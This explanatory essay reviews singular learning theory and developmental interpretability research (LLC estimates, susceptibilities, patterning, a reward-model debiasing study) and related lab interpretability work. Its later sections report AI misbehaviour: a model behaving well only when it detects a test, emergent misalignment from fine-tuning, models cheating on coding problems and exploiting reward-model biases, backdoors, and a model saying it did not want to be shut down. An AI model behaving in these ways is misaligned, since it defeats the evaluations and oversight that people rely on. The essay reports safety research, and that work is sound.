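Developers have to save checkpoints during a large training run, whether or not anyone plans to study them, because hardware fails and training can become unstable. Ettinger and colleagues include the time spent recovering from crashes in their 56 days, and Biderman and colleagues note that the BLOOM team handled instability by returning to an earlier point and skipping the data that had caused it. A lab could delete its old checkpoints after the run, but keeping 154 of them would cost little compared with the training run.

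Labs also have the original training data, while an outsider may have to measure the loss on similar data instead. Labs already have the computing clusters needed to run the sampler.

An outside researcher's main options are to use public checkpoints or train a new model. Timaeus expected to have about $2.5 million in funding for 2025, less than the estimated cost of training Olmo 3 32B once. Retraining models to fix mistakes is also expensive. EleutherAI retrained all of its Pythia models to make their settings more consistent, and also saved the early checkpoints that the first version lacked. Training both versions took 544,280 A100-hours, half of which went to the first version.

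The imbalance predates developmental interpretability. Biderman and colleagues observed in 2023 that most research connecting training to model size used models or checkpoints that were not public. They cited a study of how AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess, and noted that another team had used more OPT checkpoints than Meta, the developer, had released.

The need for many checkpoints therefore does little to explain why this work is absent from frontier labs. It better explains why Timaeus and university groups have relied so heavily on Pythia, and why nobody outside the labs can test the method on a frontier training run.

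Labs have a reason not to share their checkpoints, since a stolen copy from late in training may be almost as capable as the finished model. Early checkpoints are less valuable to a thief, but they could still reveal the model's architecture and how the lab trains it.

Outside researchers might not need the weights, though, because a lab could run the sampler on its own computers and send them only the losses. At four bytes each, the 123,200 loss values from a 154-checkpoint study would take up about half a megabyte, compared with 308 TB for the checkpoints. The lab would have to spend staff time on this and might consider the losses sensitive. The outside researchers would also find it harder to notice and fix problems with the sampler.

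Some SLT methods, such as susceptibilities, need only one checkpoint, so a lab that objected only to the number of checkpoints could start with these. Under the assumptions used for the trillion-parameter model, a single LLC estimate would cost about $440 to $2,000, before any tuning.

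## Safety uses so far and how long they took

Timaeus published target dates for its safety applications, so readers can check how slowly the work has produced results. Around the middle of 2024, Jesse Hoogland's team at Timaeus wrote in a funding proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, that the LLC was ready for models with billions of parameters, and asked for $670,000 to apply it to practical safety problems over eight months. In its review of 2024, written early in 2025, Timaeus said it aimed to demonstrate "concrete safety improvements for current frontier models" within 6 to 12 months.

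The clearest practical result came in September 2026, about a year and a half after that review, and involved a model with nine billion parameters. Most of the original projects ended without a publication or became different projects.

### What happened to the planned projects

| Planned use | Target | Outcome by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell memorisation from real ability in evaluations | April 2025 | Not published |
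| Find the limits on compressing stolen weights | April 2025 | Compression study on Pythia models, October 2025 |
| Measure how easily further training undoes safety training | Early 2025 | No result reported |
| Explain many-shot jailbreaking | Early 2025 | Not done |
| Detect backdoors | May 2025 | No detector built |
| Study simplicity bias and deceptive alignment | May 2025 | Position paper, February 2025; later work on patterning |
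| Build a small "understanding-based" evaluation | August 2025 | Merged into the unpublished memorisation project |

The project on memorisation was probably the one most relevant to labs. Two models can get the same score on a benchmark, one because it has memorised the answers and the other because it can solve the problems. Timaeus worked with UK AISI on using the LLC to tell them apart, under the name "singular psychometrics". In August 2026, Hoogland said the project had become less valuable because other researchers had independently taken up some of the key ideas, such as item response theory, a statistical method for analysing test questions. Timaeus did not publish the work, so there is no public evidence from this project that the LLC can detect memorisation in a large model.

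The work on stolen weights was meant to show how far a thief could compress a model before smuggling it out. The study came out six months late, and its LLC estimates were far too low to give a security team a usable limit.

The proposal described using refined LLCs to study safety training in open models of around seven billion parameters, in partnership with the Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit. Hoogland's closing update gives no result for this work. Timaeus also dropped its project on many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour to get the model to copy them.

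Money was part of the reason, since the proposal raised only $80,680, about 12% of what Timaeus had asked for. But Hoogland also mentioned changes in priorities, and Timaeus had about $2.5 million from other sources for 2025, so it had some choice about what to work on. Much of its effort went into new ways of measuring models.

### Susceptibilities

Timaeus planned to finish one of these tools, susceptibilities, around April 2025, and did so on time. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly the material responds to a magnetic field. In a neural network, a susceptibility measures how strongly some part of the model responds to a small change in the training data.

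Suppose a researcher replaces a small fraction *h* of the data with a different kind, such as computer code. Let φ be a quantity measured on the model, for example how much the loss rises when only one attention head's parameters vary. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes with *h*, divided by *n*β, and it has a convenient formula:

susceptibility = −covariance(φ, loss on the new data − loss on the original data)

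The averages and the covariance are over parameter settings near the trained model, which researchers sample as they do for the LLC. A made-up example with four samples for one attention head shows what the formula measures. The last two columns give the model's loss on two words, relative to its average loss.

| Draw | Rise in overall loss | Loss on word A | Loss on word B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
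| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The susceptibility is −0.025 for word A and +0.025 for word B. Changes to the head that hurt the model overall also hurt its prediction of A, which suggests that the head normally helps predict A. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". The same changes make B more likely, so the head probably normally makes B less likely, which they call "suppression".

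The formula also predicts that if A became more common in the data, draws that predict A badly would lose weight. If *n*β*h* is 0.1, each draw's weight is multiplied by exp(−0.1 × loss on A), and the average rise in overall loss falls from 0.2500 to 0.2475. This drop of 0.0025 is 0.1 times the susceptibility. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of a small change in the data without training another model.

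Baker and colleagues tested the method on the two-layer, three-million-parameter language model that Timaeus had used to study stages. They computed the susceptibilities of its 16 attention heads to 20,000 words or word fragments from each of several datasets. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers.

The first pattern was nearly the same across all heads and accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It mostly distinguished the beginnings of words from the ends. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads in the induction circuit, which continues repeated phrases, from all the others. This happened in all four training runs examined. A third pattern seemed to involve matching brackets, though less clearly.

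Susceptibilities had very little correlation with the model's loss on each word or with the effect of removing a head, so they measure something different. Earlier experiments had already identified the induction circuit by removing heads, so finding it again is a good check on the new method but does not show that it works better than the old one. The analysis needs a separate set of draws for each component, which takes a lot of computation in a large model. Baker and colleagues acknowledged that they did not understand well how the sampler's settings affect the results.

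### Clusters of responses

Each word in its context has a susceptibility for every attention head, and together these numbers form a profile of how the model responds to that word. If two words follow their contexts for similar reasons, their profiles should be similar. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Towards Spectroscopy* to look for patterns a model had learned. The title refers to the method chemists use to infer a molecule's structure from its response to different frequencies of light.

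Researchers computed profiles for 780,000 words and symbols in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and connected each one to its nearest neighbours in a graph. They then searched for groups with many connections inside and few to the outside. If a group's connections have a total weight of 100 and those leading out of it have a weight of 20, its "conductance" is 0.2. A random group has a conductance of about 1.

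The search found 510 clusters, many of which grouped symbols by function. For example, asterisks used for multiplication were in a different cluster from asterisks used to mark italics. Different letters were in the same cluster when they were variables after a multiplication sign. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their members.

Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders and found a match for 259 clusters, or 50.8%. This makes it less likely that the clusters are an artifact of one method, but does not show which method is more useful. The autoencoders also came from a different model, Pythia-70M.

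The same clusters held together when the researchers measured them in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but when they searched for new clusters in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358. Larger models presumably respond to more patterns, so the method may have had more trouble separating them. Most of the clusters concern grammar, code and punctuation. The study did not look for patterns such as deception, which a safety team would want to find.

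### Influence functions

Researchers can also use susceptibilities to measure how one training example affects a model's behaviour on another. Here φ is the loss on the second example, and the change in the data is extra weight on the first. Baker and colleagues show that this case is a Bayesian influence function.

Ordinary influence functions, which researchers inside labs have also developed, usually require inverting a matrix of the loss's curvatures. This is a problem for neural networks, where many curvatures are tiny or zero. A curvature of 0.0001 becomes 10,000 when inverted, and a curvature of zero has no inverse. The Bayesian version avoids the inversion by measuring how the two losses vary together across draws.

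*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* applies this approach throughout training. The measured effect of a training example can depend on the checkpoint, because an example that helps a model with a skill early on may later have little effect on that skill or even make it worse.

The clearest safety use of this research by someone outside Timaeus also involved Bayesian influence functions. Timaeus had planned to use LLCs to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. According to Hoogland, someone else independently proposed a similar project and successfully used Bayesian influence functions for it. He did not say who, so this is not evidence that a frontier lab has used the method.

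### Choosing data to get a wanted structure

Susceptibilities predict how a model will respond to a change in the data. In January 2026, Wang and Murfet reversed the calculation. They started with the change they wanted in the model and worked out which data should produce it, a method they called "patterning". Patterning uses the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities, which gives the smallest overall change in the data that has the desired effect.

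For example, suppose a researcher wants to weaken a model's preference for long answers. The researcher aims to raise the model's loss by 1 on questions where the longer answer is right and lower it by 3 on questions where the shorter answer is right. Each row below shows how giving one training example more weight affects the two losses.

| Training example | Loss when the longer answer is right | Loss when the shorter answer is right | Change in weight |
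|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | +1 |

The second example teaches the model to prefer long answers, so it gets less weight, while the third gets more. Together these changes raise the first loss by 1 and lower the second by 3, as intended. The calculation is exact only for small changes, because the susceptibilities change as the model changes.

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the three-million-parameter model. They used the second pattern from the susceptibility analysis to select words in the training data, then trained new models with 0, 1, 2 or 4 times the usual weight on those words. The circuit almost entirely failed to form when the words had no weight, and it formed sooner when they had extra weight. Models with four times the weight often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

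This shows that the pattern identified data that matters for the circuit. But many of the selected words continued a phrase from earlier in the text, and an ordinary search could also find such words. The four versions of the experiment differed only in how much weight the selected words received, so they do not show whether susceptibilities choose the data better than a search would.

Their other experiment is closer to a safety problem because it involved two solutions that look identical during training. The model was trained to tell whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. The researchers left strings such as "))((" out of the training data, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. The model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting, and only its answers on the missing strings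 would show which method it used.

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and looked for examples that affected one solution's LLC much more than the other's. The theory predicts that raising a solution's LLC will make training less likely to find it. They then generated more examples of these kinds and trained 100 models on each version of the data. A model that checks the nesting should get nearly all the missing strings right, while one that counts should get nearly all of them wrong.

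- With the original data, average accuracy on the missing strings was 31%.
- After they added strings that were nearly nested, it fell to 0.4%. All 100 models had learned to count.
- After they added strings that were nearly equal in count, it rose to 50%.

This is good evidence that they could influence how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, since both solutions gave the same answers to the added examples. However, the last result did not happen for the expected reason. The nearly equal strings were supposed to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and lowered it more for the one that checks the nesting. A team that relied on the theory to understand why the intervention worked would have been wrong. The results also lack a comparison with extra examples chosen by a simpler rule.

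### A reward model with nine billion parameters

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to bias in reward models, a problem that AI companies already have. A reward model is a network that scores answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, then use its scores to train an assistant. Reward models often favour long answers and elaborate formatting, and assistants learn to exploit this.

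The researchers used a test called RM-Bench, which pairs right and wrong answers written in different styles. The right answer is longer or has more formatting in the "easy" pairs, the wrong answer does in the "hard" pairs, and the styles match in the "normal" pairs. They used 74,508 pairs to train a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The model got 87.6% of the easy pairs right but only 42.4% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

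To correct this, they measured how each training pair affected the losses on the easy, normal and hard tests. They then calculated new weights for the pairs that should raise the easy loss and lower the other two, and trained the reward model again. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They also tried a version with 15 separate measurements, one for each difficulty level in each of five subject areas. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs.

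| Test | Ordinary training | 3 measurements | 15 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2, a separate test | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With three measurements, the gap between easy and hard pairs fell from 45 points to 17, so the model clearly relied less on style. But accuracy fell slightly on the normal pairs, where style gives no clue, so the model did not become better at judging content.

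The simpler version also lowered accuracy on the easy pairs by 44 points for safe requests that the assistant should answer. Wang and colleagues used the weights to investigate why, and identified 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. The method had given these pairs an average weight of only 0.27, apparently because it treated them as examples of a preference for length. Resetting those weights to 1 reduced the drop to 13 points and kept accuracy on the hard pairs just as high. Tracing a failure to specific data in this way would be useful to a training team.

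This study did compare patterning with a simpler method, reweighting the pairs by length alone, which did far worse because it overcorrected and lost much more accuracy on RewardBench 2. Patterning compares less favourably with SteerRM, an existing method that suppresses formatting features while the model is running. In its main version, SteerRM's best gain on the hard pairs was 10.3 points, with a loss of 5.5 on the easy pairs and an overall gain of 1.6. Patterning with 15 measurements gained 10.2 points on the hard pairs, lost 5.6 on the easy pairs and gained 1.7 overall. With three measurements, it gained 14.2 points on the hard pairs, compared with 13.2 for a version of SteerRM that also used RM-Bench data. These results come from different reward models, so small differences mean little.

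SteerRM is also much cheaper, because it requires no retraining. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, or roughly $10,000 at an assumed $5 per hour. That is nearly four times the GPU time estimated for 154 LLC measurements on the largest Pythia model in the compression study, and on faster chips. So an SLT method isn't necessarily cheap just because it uses a single checkpoint. The cost is still small for a frontier lab, and the weights may be reusable. Those from the 9B model raised accuracy on the hard pairs by 16.0 points in a 2B Gemma model and 13.6 in a 27B one, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B.

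The study has other limitations. RM-Bench was both the target of the intervention and the main test of its success. RewardBench 2 was more independent, but the researchers had looked at its results when choosing their settings. They also changed the data by much more than the theory allows, so they could use the theory to choose which way to move the weights, but not to guarantee the result. They used the same kind of sampler that Ji and colleagues had found could move a model's weights too far. The study tested only the reward models, so it did not show that an assistant trained with a corrected model would behave better.

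### Did the foundations have to come first?

Timaeus explained the delay in its review of 2024, saying that it had to verify the basic science and scale the techniques to larger models before it could responsibly apply the theory to safety. The safety work does depend on that earlier research. Patterning uses susceptibilities, which rely on sampling methods that researchers developed and tested for the LLC. Someone who had tried to correct a large reward model in 2023 would have had no good way to tell whether the samples were reliable.

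Timaeus was too optimistic about its near-term projects, but one of its longer-term forecasts was too cautious. The review listed new techniques for choosing the data in reward-based training as a possible result of Timaeus's long-term work, two or more years away, but the reward-model study appeared about a year and a half later.

However, the most practical result, from the reward-model study, relied on less of the earlier work than this history suggests. The study measured ordinary losses on a benchmark and did not use stages of learning or the LLCs of individual components. Wang and colleagues trace its main formula to statistical work from 1996. They also list two 2025 studies that had already applied influence functions to reward models, one to detect biases in people's judgements and the other to improve accuracy by removing training pairs. SLT helps to justify the estimates when the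 loss landscape is singular, but the study's comparisons do not show that patterning works better than ordinary influence functions.

Some supporters had doubts about the theory from the beginning. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI and informally advised Timaeus, praised the team in a comment on the 2024 proposal but said he would need more evidence than usual, because he had seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain little. A lab could reasonably have taken the same view and waited for a practical result. The reward-model study is the first such result that a training team could readily try, and labs have had only about a month to respond to it.

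## Research on training inside frontier labs

Researchers at frontier labs were comparing training checkpoints before the term "developmental interpretability" existed. At Anthropic, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 language models through training to find out how they learn to use earlier text. Their study, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, became one of the motivating examples for the 2023 developmental interpretability agenda.

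### Induction heads at Anthropic

When a token reappears in a passage, an induction head attends to the token that followed it earlier and makes the model more likely to predict that token again. The researchers illustrated this with the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book. Once induction heads had formed, a model became better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

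Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from context by comparing its average loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 early in training, rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then hardly changed. In terms of probability, the model at first gave the correct 500th token less than 1.16 times the probability it gave the correct 50th token, and later about 1.5 times. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. The researchers called this a "phase change", using the term loosely to mean a sudden change during training.

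The two changes could happen together without one causing the other, so the researchers also intervened. Induction heads normally need two layers, because a head in an earlier layer has to pass along information about the previous token. The researchers altered the architecture so that one layer was enough. One-layer models then went through the change, which they ordinarily never do, and two-layer models went through it earlier. The researchers also removed attention heads one at a time in small models. In those without MLP blocks, almost all of the benefit from context depended on induction heads.

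The evidence was much thinner for larger models:

| | Small models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 to 6 layers | 13 million to 13 billion parameters |
| Snapshots saved per model | 200 | 14 or 15 |
| Snapshots during the change | About 40 | About 1 |
| Effect of removing heads | Measured | Not measured |

The larger models' snapshots were spaced by doubling, so four of the six had snapshots at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that with so few points the coincidence in timing was less surprising. They also suggested an alternative explanation, that models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models but only medium and correlational for large ones.

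This history suggests that labs don't avoid research just because it needs many checkpoints. Anthropic trained small models for the study and saved 200 snapshots of each, and its larger models were ones already used in several other projects. But the measurements took less compute than an LLC estimate, which requires running a sampler. Checking whether a head attends to the right token takes only a single pass over some text.

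The Anthropic team also came close to the question that SLT researchers later took up, writing that the change must correspond to "some very large feature in the loss landscape", though they called their own thoughts about the connection superficial. Hoogland and colleagues at Timaeus later measured the landscape around the same change in two-layer models like Anthropic's. Anthropic's motive was partly safety, since an unwanted ability might appear just as abruptly, but the study did not inform any decision about a particular model.

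### Sudden jumps in a toy model

Later in 2022, Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, about tiny networks that have to store more features than they have dimensions. With five features and two dimensions, a network may arrange the features as the corners of a pentagon. Once one feature appears about 2.5 times less often than the others, a different arrangement does better. The network drops the rare feature and stores the other four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

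The researchers also called this a phase change, but here the term means that the losses of two arrangements cross as the data change. They noticed that gradient descent had trouble moving between arrangements, so they trained each network several times and kept the best result. Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty when they applied SLT to a version of this model.

In a short section on training, the Anthropic team tracked what fraction of a dimension each feature took up. In a larger toy network, some features jumped from one fraction to another and swapped places, and the loss fell suddenly when they did. Another network, with six features in three dimensions, learned in distinct periods, visible in the loss curve, and the geometry of its features changed in each one.

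These results led the team to suspect that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many small jumps, which is very close to the premise of the 2023 agenda. But the team described the section as a brief detour and left detailed investigation for future work. Anthropic had thus supported curiosity-driven research on networks as small as any that Timaeus studied, but how networks learn was a side topic in that research.

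### Tracing answers back to training data

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes a way to find which training examples contributed most to a given answer, rather than when a structure formed. The direct method would be to add an extra copy of one example, retrain the model and see how the answer changes. Doing this for every example would take too much compute, so the researchers approximated the result with influence functions.

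A model with one parameter shows how influence functions work. Suppose the curvature of the training loss is 4, and the slope of the loss on one example is 2. Giving that example an extra weight of 0.01 moves the parameter by about −0.01 × 2/4 = −0.005. If the score for some answer falls by 3 for each unit increase in the parameter, the score rises by 0.015, which is the example's influence. In a large model, the division by 4 becomes a matrix inversion, which makes ordinary influence functions take a lot of compute, and every candidate example needs its own gradient.

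Researchers had previously used influence functions on models with at most hundreds of millions of parameters. Anthropic applied them to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One test examined an answer in which a model said it did not want to be shut down. In the smallest model, the most influential training passages merely shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing". In the largest, they were about related ideas, such as survival instincts and AIs with humanlike emotions. The same English passages also had more influence on Korean and Turkish versions of the answer as the models got bigger.

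A small share of the training data accounted for most of the influence, but no single passage contributed much to an answer. The researchers concluded that the models were not simply reciting individual examples. They also located influence within the network and found that the middle layers tended to handle more abstract themes, while the top and bottom layers dealt with exact wording.

Timaeus's Bayesian influence functions use SLT to address this problem. Anthropic's study came three years before the 2026 patterning study, and its largest model was nearly six times the size of the nine-billion-parameter reward model used there. Anthropic's work shows that a lab was willing to fund a mathematically demanding way of linking data to behaviour, without an immediate use. It needed only finished models, so it does not show what the labs think of checkpoint studies. Anthropic presented the work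 as a contribution to forecasting and alignment in general, and said it was even more excited about extending the method to fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after pretraining.

### How narrow training produces broad misbehaviour

OpenAI researchers studied fine-tuning after other researchers found that training GPT-4o further on answers containing insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects had the same effect. They saw it again when they used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers.

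To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared the original model with its fine-tuned versions in four steps:

1. Run the models on 44 test questions and record the average activity of each feature before and after fine-tuning.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity increased, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Artificially strengthen each of these features in the original model to see whether it misbehaves, and weaken it in the fine-tuned models to see whether they improve.
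4. Read the texts that most strongly activate the features that pass this test.

Ten features controlled misbehaviour most strongly. The strongest of these responded to speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. The researchers suggested that GPT-4o had learned these characters during pretraining. A model that imitates such a character is more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the character, which then affects the model's answers to other questions.

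The most useful result for catching problems during training came from mixing good and bad examples. Misbehaviour appeared in the usual test when 25% of the health advice was bad, or 75% of the code. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active with 5% bad examples, when the test still showed no misbehaviour. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which also showed 0% misbehaviour on the test.

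This is similar to the modest hope of the 2023 agenda. But the 5% result compares finished models trained on different data, and does not show that the feature would give early warning within a single training run. The researchers also began with a known type of misbehaviour that they could easily reproduce. They partly addressed this by repeating the ranking with only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but the researchers did not know how well they could identify the harmful features without a test for the behaviour.

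In the study, training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misbehaviour caused by insecure code. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that developers check the data used near the end of training especially carefully. They also proposed an early-warning system based on features like these, but did not report that OpenAI had used one.

### Google DeepMind turns to practical problems

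In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the change, and its leader, Neel Nanda, also presented it in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). Nanda had been a core contributor to the induction-head study at Anthropic.

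The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and chooses a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem in today's models. It tries the simplest methods first. The team said it changed its approach because current models show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when someone is testing them, and because most interpretability methods struggle with large models that reason at length and use tools. It also cited disappointing progress towards full reverse-engineering, including its own.

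Much of that disappointment came from sparse autoencoders, which the team had spent much of 2024 developing. It had measured progress by how accurately and compactly they could reconstruct a model's internal activity. The team later felt that this had taught it little about whether they were useful. Practical tests were more informative. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody was looking for, but the team decided this did not justify so much investment.

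The team's main example of a better approach was an Anthropic project. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become better at detecting tests and behaved well when it detected one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's internal activity that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Interpretability contributed to this release audit through a very simple tool, without any study of how the awareness had formed.

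The new approach doesn't exclude research on training. The team described three such projects, two of them by researchers it had supervised:

- Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning something unwanted from its fine-tuning data without changing the data. They succeeded by removing the internal directions that represented the unwanted concepts during training, which could prevent emergent misalignment.
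- Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a base model with a version trained to reason. The biggest differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the model says "Wait" and reconsiders. The base model could already backtrack reasonably well once it had started, but it was poor at judging when to. When the reasoning model told it when to backtrack, it recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.
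- The team read transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro. They found some awareness of being tested and some odd expressions of frustration, which Google briefly discussed in the model's safety report.

The first project has nearly the same goal as patterning, but Casademunt and Juang changed the model's activity during training rather than the training data.

Developmental interpretability would have trouble meeting some of the Google DeepMind team's standards. The team recommends about two weeks of open-ended exploration before looking for a measurable result, whereas the 2023 developmental interpretability agenda set aside six months for sanity checks alone. The team also does not consider toy models or very small language models a good default, because their quirks may not carry over to frontier models. It warns that every extra setting in a method creates more work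 and more room for bugs, which is a problem for SGLD, a sampler that is sensitive to its settings.

The reward-model study of 2026 fits these standards much better, though a team that prefers the simplest effective method might still choose SteerRM.

The DeepMind team's position also depends on its hope for benefits within about ten years. It particularly values work that could deliver them in two to five, in case very advanced AI arrives early. It accepts that it could miss some breakthroughs as a result. Its members disagree about how much basic science to do, but agree that some part of the field should do it. They argue that basic science already appeals to researchers, so more of them should move towards practical problems.

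One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that asking how research will have an impact steers people away from the most important discoveries, and argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. They disagree about how to choose research of any kind, so agreeing that SLT is correct would not settle the question.

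Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that practical interpretability work has 30 to 60 full-time staff. The same review estimates 10 to 50 for learning dynamics and developmental interpretability, so the two areas might be similar in size. Unlike that area, the practical approach has the public backing of a frontier lab's interpretability team.

### What lab researchers have said about SLT

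The DeepMind team mentioned SLT when it explained its preference for simple methods. It said it would be "fantastic" if SLT or ambitious reverse-engineering were to "produce a complex method that verifiably works". In a footnote, it added that very complex techniques are often impractical to run on frontier models in production, so a fair test would have to account for scale.

The team welcomed SLT on the same condition it applied to other complicated approaches, that it show its value on a practical task. It did not object to the theory or to the study of training, and it did not raise the number of checkpoints as a problem. This supports the explanation that labs are waiting for useful results, at least for this team. It is unclear whether anyone there had tried to estimate an LLC, and researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI may see things differently.

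Some people with lab connections know about the method. Barez and colleagues treat developmental interpretability as one of six research orientations in their survey and explain the LLC in an appendix. One co-author, Belinda Li, lists both Anthropic and MIT as affiliations. Co-authoring such a broad survey does not show that she endorses SLT or that Anthropic uses it.

The lab studies relied on other tools, such as attention scores, the removal of components, influence functions and sparse autoencoders. The choice of tools in the 2022 papers is not evidence of the labs' opinion of SLT, because Lau and colleagues did not publish their LLC estimator until 2023. OpenAI's study came two years after the estimator. OpenAI's researchers found that sparse autoencoders quickly gave them ideas they could test, and that they made faster progress than with simpler ways of analysing the model's activity.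 For their purpose, a named feature that they could turn up or down was probably more helpful than a number describing the complexity of a component.

### Studying checkpoints without SLT

Researchers have also continued to study how induction heads form, using methods that don't require singular learning theory. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained small transformers on a task that requires them to use labels given earlier in the input. It scored each head by how much more the head attended to the correct label than to the incorrect one. The heads' scores rose as the loss suddenly fell almost to zero.

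They then cut the direct connection between the first layer's heads and the model's output. In the fully trained model, this lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. Making the same cut at earlier checkpoints showed that the first layer had once contributed directly to the predictions and later stopped. Cutting connections at a series of checkpoints can show that a network has changed its method, while SLT, as in the study by Carroll and colleagues, is supposed to explain why.

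In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues at ETH Zürich analysed the training process directly to explain how induction heads form. They proved that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the parameter space. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for an induction head appearing. They also found that the training time until it appears grows with the square of the input length.

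This is a quantitative prediction about timing under gradient-based training, which the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis does not provide. But it applies to a much simpler setting than a language model, and the proof depends on details of that setting.

Other researchers follow many features at once with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one shared set of features for several layers or models. If the models are checkpoints from the same training run, researchers can see which features appear, persist or vanish. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut did this for linguistic features in *Crosscoding Through Time*, which Shallow Review lists under developmental interpretability alongside papers from Timaeus. The OpenAI team also suggested crosscoders for comparing models after longer fine-tuning, when their internal features may have changed too much for an ordinary sparse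 autoencoder. A lab that already uses sparse autoencoders could therefore start studying checkpoints without learning SLT.

Researchers outside the lab have also followed up OpenAI's work on personas. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn compared four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning on misaligned data. Features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while those related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant became weaker. Strengthening individual features made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time.

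Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for the sources of these features. They repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This supports OpenAI's suggestion that the personas come from pretraining, but matching a feature to documents does not show when the model learned it. To find that out, researchers would have to look for the feature in checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They could use a crosscoder, an LLC estimate or both.

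## How companies choose among kinds of safety research

No frontier lab can pursue every idea in AI safety, so the absence of a method from a lab's research may have more to do with how labs choose than with the method itself. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines the safety research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI chose to do between January 2022 and July 2024. The study is now a historical record, since most of that period came before or soon after the first method for estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC).

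### What three labs published

Delaney and colleagues looked for research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked for the company. They found 80 papers and put each in the category that fitted best.

| Kind of research | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
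| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
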